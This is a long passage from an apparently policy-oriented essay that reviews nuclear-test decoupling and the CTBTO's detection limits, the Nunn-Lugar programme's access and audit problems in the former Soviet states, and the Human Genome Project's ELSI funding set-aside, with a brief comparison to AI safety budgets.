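Calibration measures how a method performs when nobody is trying to evade it. In early 1959, while seismologists were still arguing over the Hardtack II data, Albert Latter asked how a government might set off a bomb without producing the expected signal.

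Latter proposed decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. When a bomb explodes in a tight hole, it crushes and cracks the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently. The rock then springs back instead of deforming permanently, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

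Soviet negotiators were outraged and asked why a country that seriously wanted a treaty would spend time and money on ways to get round it. Hans Bethe supported a test ban but helped Latter present the theory in Geneva late in 1959. He remembered that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", and thought it implied that the Americans considered them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings the Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was valid, but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

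British scientists had already tried small TNT charges in cavities, and their results seemed to support Latter's theory. In March 1960 the United States carried out Project Cowboy, a series of larger chemical explosions in cavities. Cowboy also supported the theory, but with a factor below 300. The next step, a test with a nuclear bomb, went slowly. In 1962 the managers of Project Dribble, the part of the Vela research concerned with decoupling, planned to spend a year and $3.2 million building a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that sum and had not begun construction.

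They eventually used a cavity that a bomb had already made. The United States set off Salmon, a 5.3 kt explosion, in a Mississippi salt dome in October 1964, and Sterling, a 0.38 kt explosion, in the cavity it left in December 1966. Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than a normal explosion of that size would have produced, so the 380-ton explosion looked like one of about five tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a factor of 70 in a salt dome was still the largest on record in a 2012 National Academy of Sciences review. The review expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock.

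| Estimate | Reduction in signal | Apparent size of a hidden 1 kt explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Latter's theory, 1959 | up to 300 | 3 tons |
| Berkner panel, 1959 | about 10 | 100 tons |
| Carl Romney, testimony to Congress, 1963 | 200 | 5 tons |
| Sterling, in salt, 1966 | 70 | 14 tons |
| Academy review for rock, 2012 | 20–40 | 25–50 tons |

(The last column assumes that the apparent yield shrinks as much as the signal, which is only roughly true.)

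It was worthwhile for a government to pay its own side to invent ways of cheating, because decoupling turned out to be real. If the two governments had signed a ban without knowing about it, somebody would probably have thought of it later, and confidence in the treaty would have suffered. The Soviet complaint was understandable, but if a government refuses to look for weaknesses in a monitoring system, the search is left to people who want to exploit them.

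Testing the theory so late did cause harm. Opponents of a ban had the factor of 300 in 1959, but the Sterling test came more than three years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. When Romney, the Air Force seismologist, gave Congress his factor of 200 in March 1963, nobody could correct him with a measurement from a nuclear explosion. A programme that publishes a theoretical way to cheat therefore needs money ready to test it promptly.

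The experiments also needed to measure how hard cheating would be. A government that decouples a test must dig the cavity and dispose of the rock or brine without attracting attention. It can't reuse a cavity left by an earlier explosion, as in Sterling, unless it still has a suitable one from the years when testing was legal, because making a new one with an explosion like Salmon would be detected. It also can't know beforehand how well the cavity will work. Dribble's overruns gave some idea of the cost, even without the need for secrecy.

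Vela researchers also found a simpler way to cheat, which is to test in alluvium, a loose sediment. An explosion there produces a seismic signal only about one-seventh as strong as one in tuff. But it will probably also leave a visible hollow at the surface, which satellites may detect.

### The International Monitoring System

The network that monitors nuclear tests today belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing to enforce the 1996 treaty. By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified 293 monitoring stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The certified stations included 45 of the 50 primary seismic stations and 110 of the 120 auxiliary ones. Other stations detect sound in the ocean and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material, which can leak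 even from an underground explosion.

The organisation puts the system's detection threshold at about 500 tons. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, told reporters that he was "way less confident" about explosions below that threshold, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The 2012 academy review said that explosions of 100 to 1,000 tons could still help a country improve its weapon designs.

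The 500-ton threshold is also only a rough guide. It varies by region and applies to explosions that nobody has tried to muffle. At old test sites, analysts can sometimes detect much smaller explosions by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier explosions there. Liang cites a 2020 estimate by two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that this method could reveal explosions of a few tons or less. Analysts lose that advantage if a government moves to a new site.

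The network is becoming harder to keep running because some equipment has reached the end of its useful life and the member states adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, even for inflation. The Brussels Times reported in August 2026 that a shortage of money was threatening the monitoring (*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

### The event of 22 June 2020

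On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the area of Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025.

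Floyd (2026) responded for the CTBTO on 6 February, writing in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this conclusion. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data were insufficient to determine their cause with confidence.

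The two statements are not strictly contradictory, but the first sounded much more like a denial. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the first statement did not mention the two events. Osugi also points out that the approximate locations given for them are more than 100 km from the test site. Yeaw had described a single explosion, not two events.

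Seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. They found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can produce it too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tons. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that an ordinary explosion of that magnitude might be tens of tons, and that a large cavity could have hidden hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

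The earlier calculations help explain why the estimates differ so much. Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons by the Balapan formula and 36 tons by the Nevada one, though this comparison is crude because seismologists fitted both formulas to much larger explosions. The yield would be zero if the event was an earthquake, but could be anything from about 100 tons to 2.5 kt if it was an explosion in a cavity that weakened the signal by a factor of between 20 and 70.

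In a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Paul Richards, the seismologist and test-ban historian, places the accusation in a series of "episodic disputes about treaty violations". It only partly resembles the accusations of the 1980s, for which reviewers found no technical basis. In 2026, independent seismologists mostly say that the public data cannot settle the matter, so Yeaw's near-certainty goes beyond that evidence but does not contradict it. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but advises Germany to take the possibility seriously, partly because China has not offered a convincing alternative explanation.

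Better analysis may extract more from the old recordings. The preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* proposes searching that day's data again by waveform cross-correlation, which looks for signals that closely match those of known events. The United States has also resumed the kind of experiment it began with Cowboy. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). The Energy Department plans to use the data to check its models and refine detection algorithms.

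Inspectors might settle such a case more directly by looking for radioactive traces near the source of the signal. The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, its first full field exercise since 2014. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that the organisers had placed evidence in the landscape for the inspectors to find. Some of the roughly 250 experts played the inspection team, and others played the country under inspection. The organisers therefore knew the correct answer, as in calibration, and the inspectors also had to deal with another party.

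No real inspection can take place yet, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list and still lacks it from nine: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga ratified in 2026, but it is not on the list.

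## Gaining access to weapons in another country

A government can also gain access to another country's weapons by paying to dismantle or guard them. After the Cold War, the United States gained access to missile sites and some nuclear weapon stores in the former Soviet Union this way, under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The programme is often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

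### What each side wanted

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs the programme for the Pentagon, puts that arsenal at 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, spread over what became 15 states. Four of them had nuclear weapons on their territory: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. American officials wanted the long-range missiles destroyed. They also feared that someone would steal or sell a warhead, or that weapons scientists would take their knowledge abroad.

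The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had asked for Western help dismantling nuclear weapons, but the Russian government that succeeded him wanted more limited help. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, Russia asked for safer railcars and containers for its warheads and a new storage facility for the nuclear material from them. It did not want Americans involved in dismantling the warheads, which Russian officials said they were already doing at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Ukraine had fewer missiles to destroy but lacked Russia's equipment and experience.

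### The law and the agreements

Congress created the programme in December 1991 in a section of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. The act provided no new money. It let the president move up to $400 million from other parts of the Pentagon's budget, provided that he first certified that the country receiving help was committed to:

1. spending a substantial amount of its own on dismantling the weapons
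2. forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
3. not reusing material from destroyed nuclear weapons in new ones
4. helping the United States to verify the destruction
5. complying with arms control agreements
6. respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

Because a government only had to be "committed", the president could certify its intentions before it had done anything. Congress kept some control by requiring 15 days' notice before officials obligated any money. It also told them to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and to seek repayment in oil or other resources where the president thought it appropriate.

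The Pentagon then needed the consent of each recipient. An umbrella agreement with each government set the legal terms for all the work there. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the one for Russia in June 1992. It exempted American aid from Russian taxes and customs duties, and Russia agreed not to hold the United States or its contractors liable if the work damaged Russian property or injured Russian personnel. Without that protection, few companies would have agreed to cut up missiles containing toxic fuel.

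Under the umbrella agreement, implementing agreements set out the kind and amount of help for particular projects, and the governments amended them to add money. The recipient could delay each time its signature was needed. Russia once took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on transporting and guarding warheads because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close.

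### Equipment, contractors and audits

The United States provided goods and services instead of cash. At first it mostly shipped equipment. The missile base at Uzhur in Siberia, for example, received a bulldozer, a plasma cutter and other tools worth $584,000 in 1994, and a crane worth $390,000 the next year. Later the Pentagon hired American companies to do more of the work, and from 2001 five large contractors managed most of the projects.

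The agreements let American officials examine any equipment, training or service and inspect the records, on 30 days' notice, to check that recipients used the aid as intended. In Russia they could audit each project up to three times a year. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes the first Russian audit, which the Pentagon planned for July 1994. Russian officials questioned the procedures, and the visit took place ten months late, after the Americans assured them that it differed from an arms control inspection. The auditors were checking 115 kits for making warhead railcars safer. They saw 8 converted railcars and 32 uninstalled kits, counted a sample of parts and read the paperwork for the rest.

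The Pentagon told Congress in May 1995 that, with one classified exception, it was reasonably confident that recipients were using the aid properly. It based this on information about 9 of the 23 projects then using American equipment, and had audited only three of them. Its standard of proof was also weak. The agreements allowed recipients to use the aid only for its stated purpose, but under the audit plan for a delivery of armoured blankets, which protect warheads in transit, inspectors were to look for worn spots, folds and rips. Wear can show that a blanket has been used, but not that it has been used only on warheads. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) found that the Pentagon's reporting had since improved.

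### Why the money moved slowly

GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found that the programme had enough money but had not yet tied most of it to specific projects. By June 1994 the Pentagon had plans for $969 million of projects but had committed only $223 million and paid out about $50 million.

Much of the delay came from the recipients. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign its agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million, and the Russian parliament delayed a centre for employing weapons scientists by almost two years. Some of the delay was technical. The Pentagon had hoped to send surplus American railcars for moving warheads, but they were hard to adapt to Russian railways, so engineers spent two years developing kits to improve Russian railcars.

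The delays then cost the programme money, because Congress had given the Pentagon two years to transfer the first $400 million from its other accounts. The Pentagon missed the deadline and lost access to $212 million. Officials also struggled to find the 1993 money in other Pentagon budgets. For 1994, Congress gave the programme its own budget of $400 million. GAO objected that officials still had no long-term plan and intended to keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress found that amount acceptable.

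### The results by 2013

The Pentagon published a running count of the weapons the programme had helped to eliminate. These figures come from the last edition, DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers work up to 31 May 2013.

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
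| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 |

The programme had also paid for security improvements at 24 nuclear weapon stores and 616 train shipments of warheads to safer storage or dismantlement.

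The warhead figure is the least direct. DTRA explains that the programme deactivated "up to" 7,616 warheads by destroying the missiles associated with them. Russia destroyed warheads alone, so the figure is not a count of warheads that Americans saw destroyed. The scorecard also does not separate out the weapons that Russia would have destroyed anyway.

### Removing the weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

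The strongest evidence for the programme is its work in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1992 the three states agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory and send the warheads to Russia. Ukraine and Kazakhstan were also to eliminate the missile systems there, while Belarus was to return its mobile missiles to Russia.

Some of the obstacles in Ukraine were ordinary. At the Ukrainian government's urgent request, the Pentagon sent cranes, all-terrain vehicles, truck batteries, power saws and fuel, which Ukraine used to help return the warheads. Fuel is easy to divert, and in 1994 the Pentagon had worried about how Ukraine was accounting for it. American auditors examined the records in June 1995 and concluded that Ukraine had used the aid as intended. The United States also planned to pay more than 70% of the estimated cost of dismantling Ukraine's missiles and launchers, and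 to build a plant to neutralise the missile fuel.

The other two countries needed less help. Russia removed the warheads and the large SS-18 missiles from Kazakhstan, and the United States helped to destroy the empty silos. In Belarus, American aid went towards cleaning up former missile bases. By the end of 1996, none of the three countries had nuclear weapons.

The aid was only part of the reason. Ukraine bargained hard and, in return for its warheads, also obtained reactor fuel and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. But GAO, which was sceptical about much of the programme, judged in 1994 that the planned aid seemed crucial to dismantling the missile systems in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Russia later broke its assurances by invading Ukraine, which may make other governments less willing to accept a similar deal.

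### The rocket-fuel plant that nobody used

In 1993 Russia asked for help disposing of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel drained from the missiles it was destroying. Russian officials said that their storage tanks were full and that the country's commercial space programme could not use the fuel. The Pentagon agreed to build a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

In January 2002 American officials were ready to test the nearly finished plant. The Russian space agency then told them that nearly all the heptyl had gone to the commercial space programme. The United States had spent about $95 million over ten years on a plant with nothing to process, and in 2003 the Pentagon approved its demolition for salvage.

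GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), which draws on investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general, traces the loss to the agreement the two sides had signed. The agreement did not oblige Russia to supply any heptyl, nor did it let Americans visit the storage tanks to see how much there was. The project's managers had assumed in good faith that Russia would deliver the fuel, and never listed its use elsewhere as a risk. The Pentagon office that should have supervised them left key posts vacant from 1998 to 2003, and the policy staff who filled the gap had little experience of managing large engineering projects.

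The missiles no longer contained the fuel, so the danger that the plant was meant to remove was gone despite the waste. The Russians had found a more valuable use for fuel they had once wanted to throw away. The mistake was to let the American plans depend on a stock that the Americans had no right to inspect.

A similar failure followed a year later. The Pentagon had spent almost $100 million designing a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors, first at Perm and then, after local opposition, at Votkinsk. Votkinsk residents also protested from the beginning, but the managers did not list the land permit as a risk until April 2002. In January 2003 Russian officials reported that the regional government had refused the permit, and construction never began.

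In December 2003 the Pentagon finished a storage site at Mayak, in the Urals, to hold material from dismantled warheads. The site cost about $335 million, but Russia had still not agreed to let Americans check what went in, or confirm that none of it was taken out again for use in new weapons. Russia wanted any checks to be reciprocal, covering American material too. GAO had first warned about the missing agreement in 1994, when the project was still being designed.

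### What changed afterwards

In July 2003 the Pentagon filled the vacant posts and changed how it managed the projects. It made one senior official responsible for the risks of each project. It also divided the work into phases, with written conditions for moving from one to the next, so that managers could stop a project before spending all its money. From 2003, joint plans recorded each government's commitments, and either side could halt work if the other failed to meet them. Programme staff made 165 trips to meet their foreign counterparts in 2004, compared with 70 in the 2001 fiscal year.

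GAO interviewed 30 Pentagon officials, and 24 said the new system had improved the projects. These were the people running it, so their approval is weak evidence. Two decisions to stop work are stronger evidence. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a project to eliminate SS-24 missiles in Ukraine because it considered the Ukrainians' preferred method too risky. The next year it stopped new construction at a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, in Russia, for about three months, until Russia gave up its demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

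The Pentagon was slower to learn from finished projects. In 2001 it agreed to assess how efficient and effective its aid was, but by June 2005 it had completed 77 projects without formally reviewing any of them afterwards.

### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

Some critics thought the programme was harmful as well as wasteful. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that the programme had achieved very little and was spending money on housing for former Soviet officers and on converting arms factories to civilian production. Cato also argued that American aid eased the Russian military's budget problems, which left more money for modernising its forces and for the war in Chechnya. It wanted Congress to end the funding.

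Congress's auditors, the GAO, gave some support to the complaint about waste. In 1994 the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $123 million on converting arms factories, and the GAO found the prospects "unclear at best". Three of the four Russian enterprises chosen were to remain state-owned, and their parent companies would still make some military equipment. The Pentagon replied that it was too early to judge. Spending on housing had a more practical justification, because a base is hard to close while its officers have nowhere else to live. The U.S. Code (2010) allowed the programme to pay for housing only where dismantling strategic nuclear weapons required it and no other funds were available.

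The argument that aid freed up money in Russia's budget can hold even though the aid came as cranes instead of cash. If Russia would otherwise have bought a crane, it could spend that money on something else. This depends on whether Russia would have done the work without help, which varied between projects.

For missiles in Russia, the critics had a good case. The Pentagon had told Congress that Russia could not meet its obligations under START I, the 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, without American aid. GAO found that it could. The programme's officials agreed, but argued that aid would speed up the work and that Russia would need it for the next treaty. Russian officials said the aid might help them go faster but did not say by how much.

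The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons. Russia lacked the technical means to destroy its stockpile safely, and American officials expected it to give the expense a low priority, so there was little Russian spending for the aid to replace. The argument also doesn't apply to the missiles in Ukraine, which the country could not easily have dismantled alone. By June 1994, six months before the war in Chechnya began, the programme had paid out only about $46 million on projects in Russia. That is too little to have made much difference to the decision to fight, although the sums grew later.

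### Russia withdraws

In October 2012 Russia rejected an American proposal to renew the umbrella agreement. Russia said the proposal did not fit its ideas about "what forms and on what basis further cooperation should be built," according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). The old agreement gave Americans the right to audit work at Russian military sites, but Russians had no equivalent right in the United States. Russia had accepted those terms when it urgently needed help. By 2012 it could afford to do the work itself and had less reason to accept them.

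Three days before the agreement expired in June 2013, the two governments replaced it with a narrower arrangement under an existing multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up. Most of the joint work on nuclear security could continue, but Russia took over the work and cost of dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two countries suspended cooperation inside Russia, and American law now restricts resuming it.

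Russia has also used the programme's biological work to accuse Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support. The United States began helping Ukraine in 2005 to improve laboratories that detect and diagnose dangerous diseases, and Russia seized two of these laboratories in 2014. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the accusation a deliberate misreading of work on laboratory safety, and points out that until 2014 the same American programme had operated in laboratories owned by the Russian government.

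### The programme today

In 2004 Congress allowed the Nunn-Lugar programme to take on exceptional projects outside the former Soviet Union. Albania was the first country to benefit, after it asked for help in destroying a newly found stock of chemical weapons. The country announced their destruction in July 2007, according to the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*. Congress made such projects a normal part of the programme in 2008. The United States later helped to destroy chemical weapons from Libya and Syria. It also expanded its biological work, which covered seven former Soviet countries in 2008, to more than 30 countries.

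The programme's work changed as its geographic scope changed. According to Nikitin and Woolf, biological projects made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon programme's budget request for 2014. A disease laboratory or a border patrol may reduce danger as much as destroying a missile does, but its benefit is harder to measure.

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had $282.8 million for the programme in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. That is less than the $400 million Congress allowed for 1992, even before adjusting for inflation. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* requests $221.3 million for the following year, a cut of 22%. It still describes the programme as the department's foremost tool against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but attributes the cut to new defence priorities and an effort to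 make allies carry more of the burden. Everstine, in *Pentagon Details Cuts To International Cooperation Programs*, describes the request as part of broad reductions in the Pentagon's spending on foreign partners.

American teams still remove dangerous material from other countries. In August 2026, NNSA, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, announced that it and DTRA had removed a highly radioactive cobalt-60 source from a facility in Guatemala (NNSA, 2026).

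### What access depended on

The United States had the best access where the owner wanted the weapons gone and could not easily remove them without help. Ukraine met both conditions once it decided to disarm. Russia met them for its chemical weapons. But it never needed help dismantling warheads, and it kept Americans away from that work even when it was poorest. It also restricted visits to some former biological weapons facilities while letting Americans into some of its nuclear weapon stores.

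Owners also needed to limit what the visitors learned. The first Russian audit went ahead only after American officials had explained how it differed from arms control verification, and a request to see inside a store of weapons material led to a demand for equal access in return. After 2014, when work inside Russia had stopped, the two countries still cooperated to remove highly enriched uranium from places such as Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. Both wanted to keep it from terrorists, and neither had to open its own sites.

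American funding bought influence only while the Americans could still withhold it. They could stop construction at Shchuch'ye over a boiler house, but after they handed over the finished building at Mayak, they had little left to bargain with for inspections. They would have done better to settle the terms of access before they started to build.

Late signatures and refused visits had been common even in the programme's best years, so it was hard to tell when access was about to end. When Russia let the agreement lapse, the joint dismantling was unfinished. The last scorecard, dated about two weeks earlier, showed that the programme was still 162 mobile missile launchers short of its 2018 target.

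## Reserving part of a science budget for its social effects

The scholars who studied the social effects of the Human Genome Project worked close to the scientists, whereas Russia could keep American inspectors away from its warheads even while taking American money. The scholars' problem was that the project they were studying paid for their research.

The arrangement began at a press conference in October 1988, when James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was taking charge of the human genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Answering a reporter, he announced that 3 to 5% of the budget would go to research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The announcement surprised the members of Congress who funded NIH as much as it did the scientists, according to *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996), an assessment by the bioethicist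 who first ran the ELSI programme.

It addressed existing worries about genetics. Geneticists would soon be able to test for many diseases that doctors could not yet treat, and people who tested positive might lose a job or their insurance. American states had also once used theories of heredity to justify sterilising people by force. But some of Watson's colleagues thought publicity would make matters worse. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the problems were already public, and the official asked why he wanted to draw more attention to them.

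The project's other sponsor, the Department of Energy (DOE), agreed to set aside 3% only after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials at a 1989 hearing that a set-aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. NIH began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. In 1993 Congress required NIH by law to set aside "not less than 5 percent". In practice, NIH's genome institute applies the percentage to its grants to outside researchers, not to its whole budget.

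The NIH programme's annual spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23 million in 2021. Dolan and colleagues report that by the end of the 1999 fiscal year it had spent more than $58 million in total, and the DOE programme $18.2 million. The DOE programme closed after the project finished. By 2014, the NIH total had reached nearly $317 million, for more than 480 projects (Benowitz, 2014, *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*). These sums are small for genome science. By 1993 the NIH programme had awarded a total of about $10 million, the same amount that one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year.

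Reserving a percentage of the budget spares the programme a yearly fight for money, and proposals to reserve a share of AI budgets for safety appeal partly for the same reason. But it ties spending to the size of the main project rather than the size of the problem. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's advisers in 1996, called it absurd to spend 95% on sequencing and 5% on its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" The law also left the genome institute to decide which questions to fund.

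### Grants chosen by peer review

NIH distributed the money much as it did for laboratory science. Scholars proposed their own studies. A panel of ethicists, lawyers, geneticists and others judged the proposals, and the institute's advisory council then gave them a second review.

Juengst argues that this put researchers as far from government influence as public money allows. Grantees used their freedom to criticise. One analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and another questioned the assumption that genes explain most disease. A geneticist who sat in on a review meeting called it the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst knew of one serious breach of this independence, when NIH cancelled a conference on genetics and crime that reviewers had approved. NIH reinstated the conference's grant after a national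 controversy.

The drawback was that only people who could write a grant application had a say. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant, assessed the programme for the Institute of Medicine in a paper whose title included the phrase "A Missed Opportunity?". Drawing on official documents, congressional hearings and interviews with insiders, she found that the first grants, worth nearly $900,000, had gone to eight white men who already specialised in the subject. They published in academic journals that few policymakers read. Peer review could not ensure that anybody studied the most urgent questions, though it could ensure that each study was good.

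The programme was also slow. Once researchers had found the gene for cystic fibrosis, laboratories could test healthy people to see whether they were carriers. In 1991 the programme invited studies of how to offer the test without misleading or harming people, and the studies began in 1992 with about $1 million. In August 1992 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published its own report on the subject, and by early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate. Hanna predicted that the studies would add little to the policy debate.

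She was right about the timing, but she wrote too early to see how doctors would use the results. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, a history by Boyer and McEwen, two long-serving directors of the programme, reports that the studies were the basis for an NIH conference in 1997. Two medical societies then turned its recommendations into guidelines for their members.

### An advisory group without authority

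A working group of seven experts in genetics, law and ethics advised both agencies. Its members were technically temporary consultants, whom the genome institute's director could dismiss at any time. They had no regulatory power, and their first job was to decide what needed study. After Congress pressed Watson for practical results, he urged the group to take on policy as well.

The group had no formal powers, but it could still start a debate. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against disability discrimination at work, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission left the group's recommendations out of its final rules. Three years of negotiation followed, involving ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, and in 1995 the commission accepted that the law covered genetic testing of job applicants.

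The group brought insurers, patients' organisations and scholars together in a task force on insurance. In 1993 the task force recommended that insurers should not use any information about a person's health, genetic or otherwise, to refuse health cover. The group's chair, Nancy Wexler, briefed Hillary Clinton on the recommendations at an awards dinner. The Clinton administration included them in its health reform bill, which did not pass.

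Hanna considered this way of working the programme's basic flaw, because the programme had neither the authority to change policy nor a reliable way to reach the people who did. A House committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1992 and proposed a separate advisory commission. Juengst replied that no single commission could change laws, medical practice and public attitudes at once. He wanted an "un-commission", a lasting community of scholars who would take their findings to whichever body could act on them. He pointed out that most of the critics were campaigning for a new national bioethics body, but he was defending a programme he had run.

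### The quarrel of 1996

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, wanted the working group to concentrate on practical policy, and gave it two professional staff and a broader membership. But early in 1996 he vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and in February the group's new chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned. She accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and position statements, and later complained that Collins had added a genome scientist as a voting member without consulting the group. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but conceded that the group needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

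In April, Collins and his counterpart at the DOE appointed 11 outside experts to evaluate the arrangement. The joint NIH/DOE committee (1996) read the agencies' documents, interviewed past and present officials and members of the working group, and invited public comments. It wanted the research to stay inside the genome project, in touch with the science, but did not think agencies set up to map genes should also develop policy on health insurance or employment. Within NIH, one ELSI task force was a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council, which made it hard for other agencies to work with the task force.

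The committee therefore proposed splitting the work. A small panel would review the grants, and NIH would coordinate research ethics across its institutes. A separate advisory committee would develop genetics policy under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The evaluators thought this position offered "the greatest independence that can be achieved within government".

The rest of the working group resigned, and its policy work had ended by 1997. The health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and a successor with a wider remit lasted until 2011. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine planning. Dolan and colleagues allow that Collins may instead have wanted to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda. The evaluation came two months after Andrews resigned, which makes it hard to believe that routine planning was the whole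 explanation, but the case for moving policy work elsewhere does not depend on Collins's motives.

### Working inside the genome institute

In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first reference sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the donor and their relatives could face discrimination. Staff at the two agencies worked with the scientists on a procedure for recruiting more donors and obtaining proper consent, and issued the first guidance on the subject in 1996. An outside commission might well have heard about the problem too late to change the plan.

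Scholars had even more influence on the International HapMap Project, which studied how DNA varies between populations. They advised on which populations to include and how to label them, and insisted that researchers consult local communities as well as individual donors. This slowed the work and annoyed some scientists, but it helped protect the project from the charges of exploitation made against earlier research.

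Because the programme was inside the genome project, nobody used it to ask whether the project was worth doing. A 1991 workshop ranked the main policy questions for research but did not rate that one. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, thought this reasonable, because a project is the wrong body to fund an independent judgement of its own priority. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, decided not to seek NIH money so that nobody could doubt its independence.

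Hanna found only one grant, of $100,000, for studying the project's effects on science itself. The working group had left commercial questions to other staff at the institute. Yet Watson soon clashed with the director of NIH over gene patents and conflicts of interest, and these disputes contributed to his resignation.

Reserved money can also encourage researchers to exaggerate, because a scholar whose grants depend on genetics being especially dangerous has some reason to conclude that it is. Clinical geneticists complained that ELSI scholars made genetic information seem uniquely frightening, and other critics warned of "ethics hype", in which speculation about harm replaces evidence.

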